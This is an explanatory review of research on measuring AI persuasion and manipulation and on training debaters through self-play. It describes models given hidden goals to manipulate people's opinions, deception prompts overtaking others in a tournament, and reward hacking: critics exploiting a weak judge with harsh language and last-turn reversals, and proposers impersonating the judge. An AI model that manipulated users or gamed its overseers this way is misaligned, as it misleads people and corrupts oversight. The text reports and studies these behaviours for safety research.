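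Even with a good control, the measure depends on what people say about themselves. Some may report a change because they think the researcher wants one, while others may stay close to their first answer to appear consistent. People can also react very differently from the average. Moore and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after every turn, and could then sort them into 44 who barely moved and 40 who moved by about 44 points on average. This shows that an average change of 20 points may not match how far any one person moved. It doesn't prove that there are two types of people, because sorting people by how far they moved will always produce a group that moved further.

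A change in attitude doesn't show how the model produced it either. In the Anthropic experiment, the most persuasive of four prompts allowed models to invent facts and sources.

### How a few points become 50 per cent

Reports of persuasion experiments often give relative gains, which can sound much larger than the change in opinion. If further training raised the effect in the invented example from 9 points to 13.5, the developer could call the model 50 per cent more persuasive, although it would move people by only 4.5 more points. An increase from 2 points to 3 would also be a 50 per cent gain.

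Such a small gain is also hard to detect. With the same standard deviation of 25, a researcher would need almost 10,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models. An experiment with a few hundred people may therefore find no gain even when there is one.

Published relative effects also need converting to absolute ones. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained a 27 per cent gain by instructing models to supply facts, which amounted to 2.26 points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation reduced belief change by 78 per cent. This was a substantial absolute difference, from 15.3 points without the warnings to 3.3 with them. Reports of such results should give both the relative and absolute figures, because a 78 per cent reduction in a one-point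 effect would hardly matter.

### Choices and follow-ups

Moving a slider commits people to nothing, so a stronger test is whether they will act, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment for taking part. A parent who says she now supports uniforms but won't give a pound to a campaign for them may have said so only to be polite. She may also agree with the campaign but need the money, so not donating doesn't prove that the conversation had no effect. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings.

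A donation counts as this kind of evidence only if a person makes it. Some automated tests also report dollars donated, but the donor is a model with no money, so the result measures how a simulated listener responds.

These tests usually take place within minutes of the conversation, and a change in opinion can fade. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, many of the people whose opinions changed most did so early and had partly changed back before it ended. A follow-up weeks later shows whether any of the change remains. Moore and colleagues cite work by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for weeks. Researchers also have to follow the control group, because news and friends change opinions in the meantime, and check whether people who drop out differ from those who return. Such studies are still uncommon, so *A Meta-Analysis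 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for more long-term research in realistic settings.

A lasting change may still come from manipulation, so a researcher also has to examine what the model wrote.

### Tactics and effects in the same conversations

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro that recorded attitudes, choices and manipulative tactics together. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or one between two fictitious health supplements.

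The researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups. People in two of the groups exchanged at least five messages with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the explicit steering group, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering group, they did not instruct it to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading material.

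Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers converted the ratings into two yes-or-no outcomes. For people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, they recorded whether the opinion flipped by crossing the midpoint, and for the rest, whether it strengthened by at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Oddly, moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while moving from 5 to 45 doesn't.

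In the policy studies, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group invented by the researchers. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an additional bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The percentages below come from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published.

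| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
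| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper gives these comparisons as odds ratios, which can also mislead if read as ratios of percentages. In finance, preferences strengthened in 49 per cent of cases with explicit steering and 17 per cent with the cards, so they were about three times as likely to strengthen with steering. The odds ratio is 4.76 because it compares odds of 316 to 328 with odds of 99 to 489.

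Conversation had its largest effects in finance. It also beat the cards on policy opinions and petitions, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the model that wasn't instructed to manipulate strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

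Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, even though their opinions strengthened less. Measuring only opinions would not have shown this.

The researchers counted tactics by having a model judge check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards another group, doubt about other people or institutions, doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent with non-explicit steering.

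Explicit steering made manipulative replies more than three times as common, but none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) doesn't reliably predict how much its conversations change what people believe or do (efficacy). The results don't show that manipulation is ineffective. Explicit steering did produce more strengthened preferences in finance and more flips in health, where the researchers didn't count manipulative cues.

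Results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources. Appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

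### What a count of tactics can show

This is a problem for evaluating a trained model by counting tactics in its transcripts. Suppose self-play reduced the share of manipulative replies from 30 to 9 per cent. That would be an improvement if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as many philosophers think. But the policy results suggest that the model might still change as many minds as before.

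Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in conversations about everyday advice. They had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Models that predicted the belief change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people.

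The counts of manipulative cues may themselves be wrong. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used agreed with experts 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. On a deliberately difficult set, its accuracy against other human raters was 57 per cent. Experts agreed with those raters no better than chance, and only slightly with the judge, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a manipulative cue.

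A list of cues also misses some forms of manipulation. A model could give a parent five true facts about uniforms and conceal the cost, or overwhelm her with forty claims, without using any of the eight cues.

Replacing people with simulated participants also changed the counts. In simulated policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies with explicit steering and 22.3 per cent with non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants probably behave differently from people in conversation. A manipulation rate from self-generated dialogue may therefore be a poor estimate of the same model's rate with people.

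Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. To isolate the effect of manipulation, a researcher would have to randomly vary the tactics while keeping the arguments the same.

### Developers' own tests

Google DeepMind included earlier results from this research in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a November 2025 report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. The comparison of cue rates first appeared in the 2026 paper. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models also commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation that causes significant harm, which researchers could not ethically inflict on participants in an experiment.

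OpenAI published two automated tests in 2024. In MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from another model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to make another model say a codeword without noticing. The listeners in both tests are models, so the results provide no direct evidence about people.

Scores in manipulation games also depend on the model's cooperation. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran adapted versions of two such games and scored each refusal as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, yet it ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. To learn what such a model could do if its safeguards failed, a developer would have to test a version that doesn't refuse.

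## Does debating copies of itself make a model better at arguing?

Researchers who train models to debate mostly want a better way to supervise AI and care about persuasion only as a means to that end. So they usually report both how often a trained debater wins and how often the judge picks the right answer.

### The 2018 proposal

A person can train a system by rewarding good answers only if she can recognise them, which gets harder as systems come to know more than she does. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training copies of a system to argue with each other. Two copies see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and that copy wins while the other loses.

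In the paper's example, two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person judging the debate then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare every destination in the world.

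The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and self-play might find that strategy as it found good moves in Go. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because Bob improves whenever Alice does.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Suppose Alice tells a judge how many prime numbers are below a million. The judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to divide it again. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can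 check. In general, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in a very large class, called PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly. Without an opponent to challenge the answer, the judge can only settle problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only an analogy. People judge less reliably than algorithms, and an argument about school uniforms doesn't split neatly into halves. The researchers also worried that people might believe whatever fits their existing opinions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were much better than them at persuasion and deception.

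The paper's only machine-learning experiment used images rather than language. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. They then had an honest player and a lying player each name a digit and take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images, but on only 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Both players chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game and learned nothing from playing, so the experiment tested the rules of debate but didn't show what a debater would learn from practice.

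Irving and colleagues' proposal let both debaters defend the same answer, so neither had to lie. Most later experiments don't allow this, which matters for persuasion. Researchers who later trained debaters on reading questions assigned one side the right answer and the other a wrong one, to see whether the judge could tell which was right. Their models therefore spent half their practice defending false answers and earned a reward whenever the judge accepted one.

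### An early attempt with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters by reinforcement learning, starting from versions of Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, with the choices cut to two. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge, another model, saw only the question, the two answers and the speeches. A program marked the quotations in the speeches that really came from the passage. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's.

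The reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, if the judge gave one answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the winning speech received log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the losing speech −1.4.

Later versions of the debater had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, so the training worked in a narrow sense. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the model was getting better at finding evidence for its side. But the debater's skill had no strong effect on how often the judge was right.

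The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent in an experiment that also trained the judge on the correct answers. A judge that received the same training but saw no speeches stayed at about 67 per cent. So the speeches helped the judge, and training helped it use them better, but the debaters' practice did little to make the speeches more useful. Accuracy also depended heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were, which suggests that a skilled speaker could often win with the wrong answer. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak for debate to show its benefits.

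### Training an 8-billion-parameter debater

The following year, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first experiment in which training debaters to win also made the judge more accurate. They used a small model, and later experiments have used much more capable ones.

The debates used difficult questions from QuALITY, and the judge again could not see the story. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. As in the debate about uniforms, each side gave an opening speech and then a reply.

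The model was a small version of Llama 3 with a context window long enough for a whole story. It first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches through supervised training, 564 by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4 Turbo. Each GPT-4 Turbo speech had been selected from 32 drafts as the most persuasive. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, was trained on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. Roughly a tenth of those verdicts may have been wrong.

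Self-play came next. Ordinary DPO only uses the information that one speech is better than another, so it treats a narrow win like a decisive one. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to take account of how much better the judge thought a speech was. Their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = H(P, P_\theta) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

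and

$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, which contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches.
- $y_0$ and $y_1$ are two speeches for the same side, and $y_w$ is the one with the higher reward.
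- $r(y)$ is the reward for a speech, which is the confidence the judge is expected to have in that side at the end of the debate.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write speech $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a fixed reference copy.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.
- $P$ is the target, meaning how strongly the model should prefer $y_0$, and $P_\theta$ is how strongly it prefers it now, compared with the reference copy.
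- $H$ is the cross-entropy, $-P\log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$, which is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$.
- $\gamma$ sets how much a difference in reward counts (7 for debate), and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from the reference copy (0.5).
- $\alpha$ is the weight of the last term (0.005), which makes the better speech more likely in absolute terms.

The last term helps with the problem Lambert describes, in which DPO lowers the probability of both replies. The paper prints it as $+\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$, but minimising that would make the better speech less likely, the opposite of the effect described in the text. The researchers presumably meant the logarithmic form above.

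### One question, worked through

Arnesen and colleagues estimate the reward for a speech by branching the debate. One question in the paper is why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. Debater A says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and debater B says they want to make money.

Suppose A is the side being trained. A writes two different openings and B writes one, which gives two versions of the first turn. In each version A then writes two follow-ups and B writes one, so there are now four complete debates. The judge reads each of them and reports its confidence in A's answer (the numbers here are invented):

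| A's opening | A's follow-up | Judge's confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.90 |
| First | Second | 0.70 |
| Second | First | 0.65 |
| Second | Second | 0.55 |

An opening is worth the average of the debates that grew out of it. The first opening scores (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80, and the second scores (0.65 + 0.55)/2 = 0.60. With γ = 7, the target preference for the first opening is

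$$P = \sigma(7 \times 0.80 - 7 \times 0.60) = \sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80.$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so $P_\theta$ is 0.5. To reach 0.80, the difference in square brackets has to grow to 1.4/0.5 = 2.8, so the first opening has to become about 16 times more likely relative to the second than it was at the start ($e^{2.8} \approx 16$). Ordinary DPO would set the target at 1 and keep increasing the difference.

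The follow-ups form two more pairs. The two after the first opening score 0.90 and 0.70, so the target is again about 0.80. The two after the second score 0.65 and 0.55, and the target is only $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 0.67, because the judge's scores are closer together. Each opening's score is a rough average of only two debates, so an unlucky follow-up can make a good opening look bad. Graded targets at least give small differences, which may be accidental, less weight than large ones.

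The researchers repeated this for both sides of 1,252 questions, with three pairs per side, for a total of 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and used the improved model to produce another 7,512. Then they went back to the supervised model and trained it on both sets. They never told the debater which answers were correct.

Using the judge's confidence seems to have helped. In a preliminary comparison, models trained with two other graded rewards, both based on logarithms of the confidence, beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67 and 71 per cent of debates. Both narrowly lost to the version described here.

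### What the practice changed

The fully trained model was more persuasive to its judge than the supervised model. It won 67 per cent of its debates against the other versions of the model, while the supervised model won 31 per cent. When the two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5 per cent of the time.

The 4-point rise in the judge's accuracy is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also more informative than the win rate. Each test debate was between two copies of the same model, one of them defending a wrong answer, so tricks that work equally well for true and false answers would not have made the judge more accurate. Accuracy improved both on questions the supervised model answered correctly itself and on those it didn't.

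The trained debater's speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words from the story than the supervised model's. This explains some of the gain, because verified quotations are the best evidence available to a judge who can't see the story.

The consultants are a useful comparison because they trained without an opponent. They persuaded the judge about half the time after training, up from 36 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained consultant used 70 per cent fewer quotations than before training, though this figure is very uncertain. In its second speech, 98 per cent of the quoted material was repeated from its first, although it had been prompted to give new material.

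Arnesen and colleagues then had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, read the speeches. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so versions of the model that did well with one did well with the other. The correlation for the consultants was only 0.51. Apparently the consultants had learned partly what appealed to their own judge, while the debaters had learned something more general. It is hard to say how general, because OpenAI developed both judges and they may share many preferences. The correlation also compares the order of the models and is a poor measure of how much they improved.

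This is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to argue better from its own debates, at least when it starts with supervised training and the judge is trained on people's verdicts. It doesn't show that the model acquired a broad skill. Much of the gain may come from quoting more, which a better prompt might also have produced. Quoting would be less useful in a debate with no hidden text, such as one about school uniforms. The researchers point out that access to a story may be a poor substitute for the reasoning advantage future systems could have over their judges. Two years later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the result as evidence that self-play training improves judge accuracy, but describes the wider record of debate experiments as mixed.

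### Replies added little

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge the same kinds of speeches in several formats. The accuracy figures are averages over all versions of each model.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
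| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by speakers who never saw each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, by speakers who could reply | 77% |

Letting the judge compare both answers side by side accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate. All other differences, including the replies and the training, account for the remaining 2.

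The transcripts contain apparent refutations. In the debate about the travelling family, each debater uses its second speech to accuse the other of misreading a quotation. But the judge seems to have made little use of such exchanges. When the researchers trained separate models to give only one speech each, with no chance to reply, the judge was just as accurate as in the longer debates.

Having an opponent seems to have mattered more during training than during the debate itself. With one speech each, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the last consultant was not statistically significant. A speaker trained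 against an opponent probably gets less reward for unsupported claims, because the judge can see a better-supported speech next to them.

So the model learned to present a case, but there is much less evidence that it learned to rebut one. This limits what we can conclude about persuading people, who usually raise objections. For example, a parent who dislikes school uniforms because of their cost may not be persuaded by more quotations from the school's policy.

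### Selecting arguments instead of training a speaker

Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes use best-of-N selection instead, assuming that training would push the model towards the speeches the judge selects. Akbir Khan and colleagues, whose judges included people, used this method to produce debaters of different strengths before Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs.

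Gould and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train critics, which point out errors in another speaker's answer. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. The critic may already have been about as useful as it could be. Alternatively, because self-play selected for persuasiveness rather than accuracy, the more convincing criticisms may not have been correct more often.

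*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also involved no training, found that debate helps a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If this is right, a debater's practice in sounding convincing won't help a judge unless the debater also knows something the judge doesn't. In the reading experiments, the debaters always had that advantage because only they could see the story.

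Best-of-N selection may also underestimate what training can do. It can only choose among speeches the model already writes occasionally, while long training can make rare speeches common and then improve on them. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, training and best-of-N selection each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining them raised the ratings further than either did alone.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved a model's instructions without changing the model itself. They began with 35 prompts, five from each of seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of one model used the prompts to debate QuALITY questions before a model judge. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of the prompts and had a language model write variations on the rest,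 for 20 generations. As a check on the method, they kept the worst prompts instead of the best in one family, called "inept".

The experiment compared two ways of choosing which prompts survived. In the persuasion version, a prompt gained rating points by winning debates, whether or not its answer was correct. In the truth version, two prompts formed a team and gained points when the judge picked the correct answer. The debate rules were otherwise the same.

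Prompts selected for persuasion did about as well on new questions as those selected for truth, or better, and the gap between their results on old and new questions was up to 13.94 per cent smaller. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade encourages reasoning that transfers better. The size of the gap is weak evidence for this, because a method can also narrow it by doing worse on the old questions. Some of the experiments used only three, five or ten questions, so chance differences between questions matter a lot.

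In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, higher-rated prompts also led to more accurate judgments (correlation 0.892). The test included all seven families, even the one the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which may account for part of the correlation.

The order of the prompt families is more worrying. In the run shown in the paper, the rationality prompts improved fastest and led for most of the experiment, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations of one run are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that the arguments that win early in a competition will still win after much longer practice.

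Reedi and colleagues selected prompts by win rate, which is a measure of persuasion, but no model learned anything from the debates. Any gain came from prompting, as with Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions.

### Debates in which nobody has to win

Other studies train models on debates in which the speakers cooperate to find the right answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) introduces a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, for a set number of rounds. The method treats the majority's final answer as correct. If three agents' final answers to a maths problem are 12, 12 and 15, the two replies that reached 12 become examples to follow and the third becomes an example to avoid. The agents can learn from these examples through supervised fine-tuning,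 preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

This method trains agents on self-generated dialogue, but its tests measure reasoning, not whether an agent has become better at changing another's mind. An agent could earn the same reward by convincing the others or by giving in to them, so the training could teach a model to agree as easily as to argue.

Agreement may also be a poor sign of sound reasoning. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) studied an ordinary debate system that answered medical questions, and compared the explanations of agents that had reached the same answer. After debating, the agents contradicted each other less often, but their reasoning became less similar. A method that rewards only the shared answer would give all these explanations the same credit.

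*Learning from Self-Debate* rewards correct final answers, but an additional test comes closer to measuring argument. A language model rated how well a 4-billion-parameter model identified the main conflict in a debate and criticised the positions in it, and it rated the critiques higher after training. This suggests that practice in reasoning can improve a skill that a good debater needs, but the ratings came from a model and did not measure any change of opinion.

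## Does the model learn sound arguments or ways to exploit its judge?

In the reading experiments, a program checked the quotations, so the speaker with better evidence had an advantage. Most arguments have no such check. In 2026, two groups trained debaters on mathematics problems, where the judge has to follow the reasoning. Both found that the proposed solutions became more accurate, but one also found that the judge became much less reliable during training, while the other found that debate protected the judge against this.

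### When convincing a judge rewards the truth

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Even where it holds, training might not produce honest debaters. Debaters that train only against honest opponents could forget how to refute lies, then lose to a copy of themselves that lies.

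*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that in some debates a compelling lie may beat the correct answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) discusses one remedy, which is for the judge to vote against any debater caught lying. This only works if the opponent can expose the lie. An argument may be so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the faulty step, in which case the failure to refute it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

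A short calculation shows how much a judge rewards the truth. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of answers it accepts is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

If the model's accuracy rises by one percentage point, $p$ rises by $t-f$ points. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that $f$ rises by one point, $p$ rises by $1-a$ points. Greater accuracy therefore raises $p$ only to the extent that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and exploiting the judge raises $p$ most when the model is often wrong.

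*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this breakdown to explain an experiment with school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned through DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 21 per cent. At the start, the judge accepted 96 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones ($f$). By the calculation above, an extra point of accuracy would raise acceptance by 0.31 points, while an extra point of $f$ would raise it by 0.79.

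Training raised the acceptance rate from 72 to 94 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. In the run for which Zhou gives the full breakdown, $t-f$ fell to 0.06, so by the end a right answer earned hardly more reward than a wrong one. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation in acceptance disappeared. It was also much smaller when the model could reason step by step, because it made fewer mistakes. The model had no opponent, so this setup is closer to consultancy than to debate.

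A frozen judge adds to the problem because the model can keep earning rewards from any error it discovers in the judging. In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers suggest that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in training prevents this. A judge weaker than the model has more flaws and is less able to check an answer by working it out itself.

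An opponent might help by exposing wrong answers, which lowers $f$. But an opponent rewarded for every rejection can also win by getting the judge to reject right answers, which lowers $t$.

### Better proposals and harsher critics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B models to debate competition mathematics. A proposer gave a solution, a critic responded, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the proposal. In a longer version, the proposer could answer the criticism, and the critic then responded again. The researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another on verified answers.

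Accuracy on new questions rose in every case. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on verified answers. When Qwen3-30B was itself the judge, the methods gave similar results, because that judge was nearly perfect at the start and a critic could add little.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals. The critics had learned to condemn proposals in harsh, emotive language whether or not they had found a mistake. They had also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then reverse their position in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge became less reliable in the same way, but more slowly.

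Proposals could improve under a judge that was increasingly unfair to them, as they did, if the judge still accepted right proposals more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepted only 30 per cent of right proposals and 10 per cent of wrong ones, a right proposal would still be three times as likely to earn a reward. The training method also compared several proposals for the same question, so a proposer that lost most of its debates could still learn which solutions lost less often.

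These are early results. The researchers showed runs from a single random seed and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the one-sided comparison, so they did not claim that debate was the better method. The evidence that critics exploited the judge is more convincing, because it appeared with both judges and in the transcripts, and it was not the result the researchers hoped for.

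### Debate with short critiques

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in an American competition for school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training and could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. The proposer initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon solved more.

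For each debate, the judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critics could reason privately at length, but they were penalised if the critique they showed the judge exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, although the judge's approval continued to rise. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. A model trained on verified answers reached 77.3 per cent. Using the unrounded figures, debate therefore recovered

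$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on verified answers.

The 45 per cent is a gain of about two percentage points, and it is sensitive to small changes in the figures. The result for verified answers comes from a single run. If its true peak were 75.85 per cent, the lower end of the paper's 95 per cent interval, debate would have recovered 66 per cent of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but say this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

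More importantly, accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment would be hard to use.

To detect exploitation, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts reveal nothing about which answers are right, and −1 when every verdict is wrong:

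$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

As before, $a$ is the share of answers that are right, and $p$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts. $t$ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each invented example below has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge (invented data) | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
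|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Exploited by the proposer | 68 | 2 | 26 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Exploited by the critic | 21 | 49 | 3 | 27 | 0.21 |

When the proposer exploits the judge, the judge's accuracy falls only from 80 to 72 per cent, because most of the answers it accepts happen to be correct. The MCC falls much further. It also falls when a critic makes the judge too severe, so it can be used to detect exploitation by either side. When the MCC reaches zero, $t$ equals $f$, and the proposer gains nothing by being right.

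In the DeepMind experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. The fall could mean that the proposer learned to exploit the judge, or that it stopped making obvious mistakes and left only subtle ones, which are harder to judge. The transcripts support the first explanation. Nearly a third of the way through training without a critic, about 90 per cent of the proposer's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

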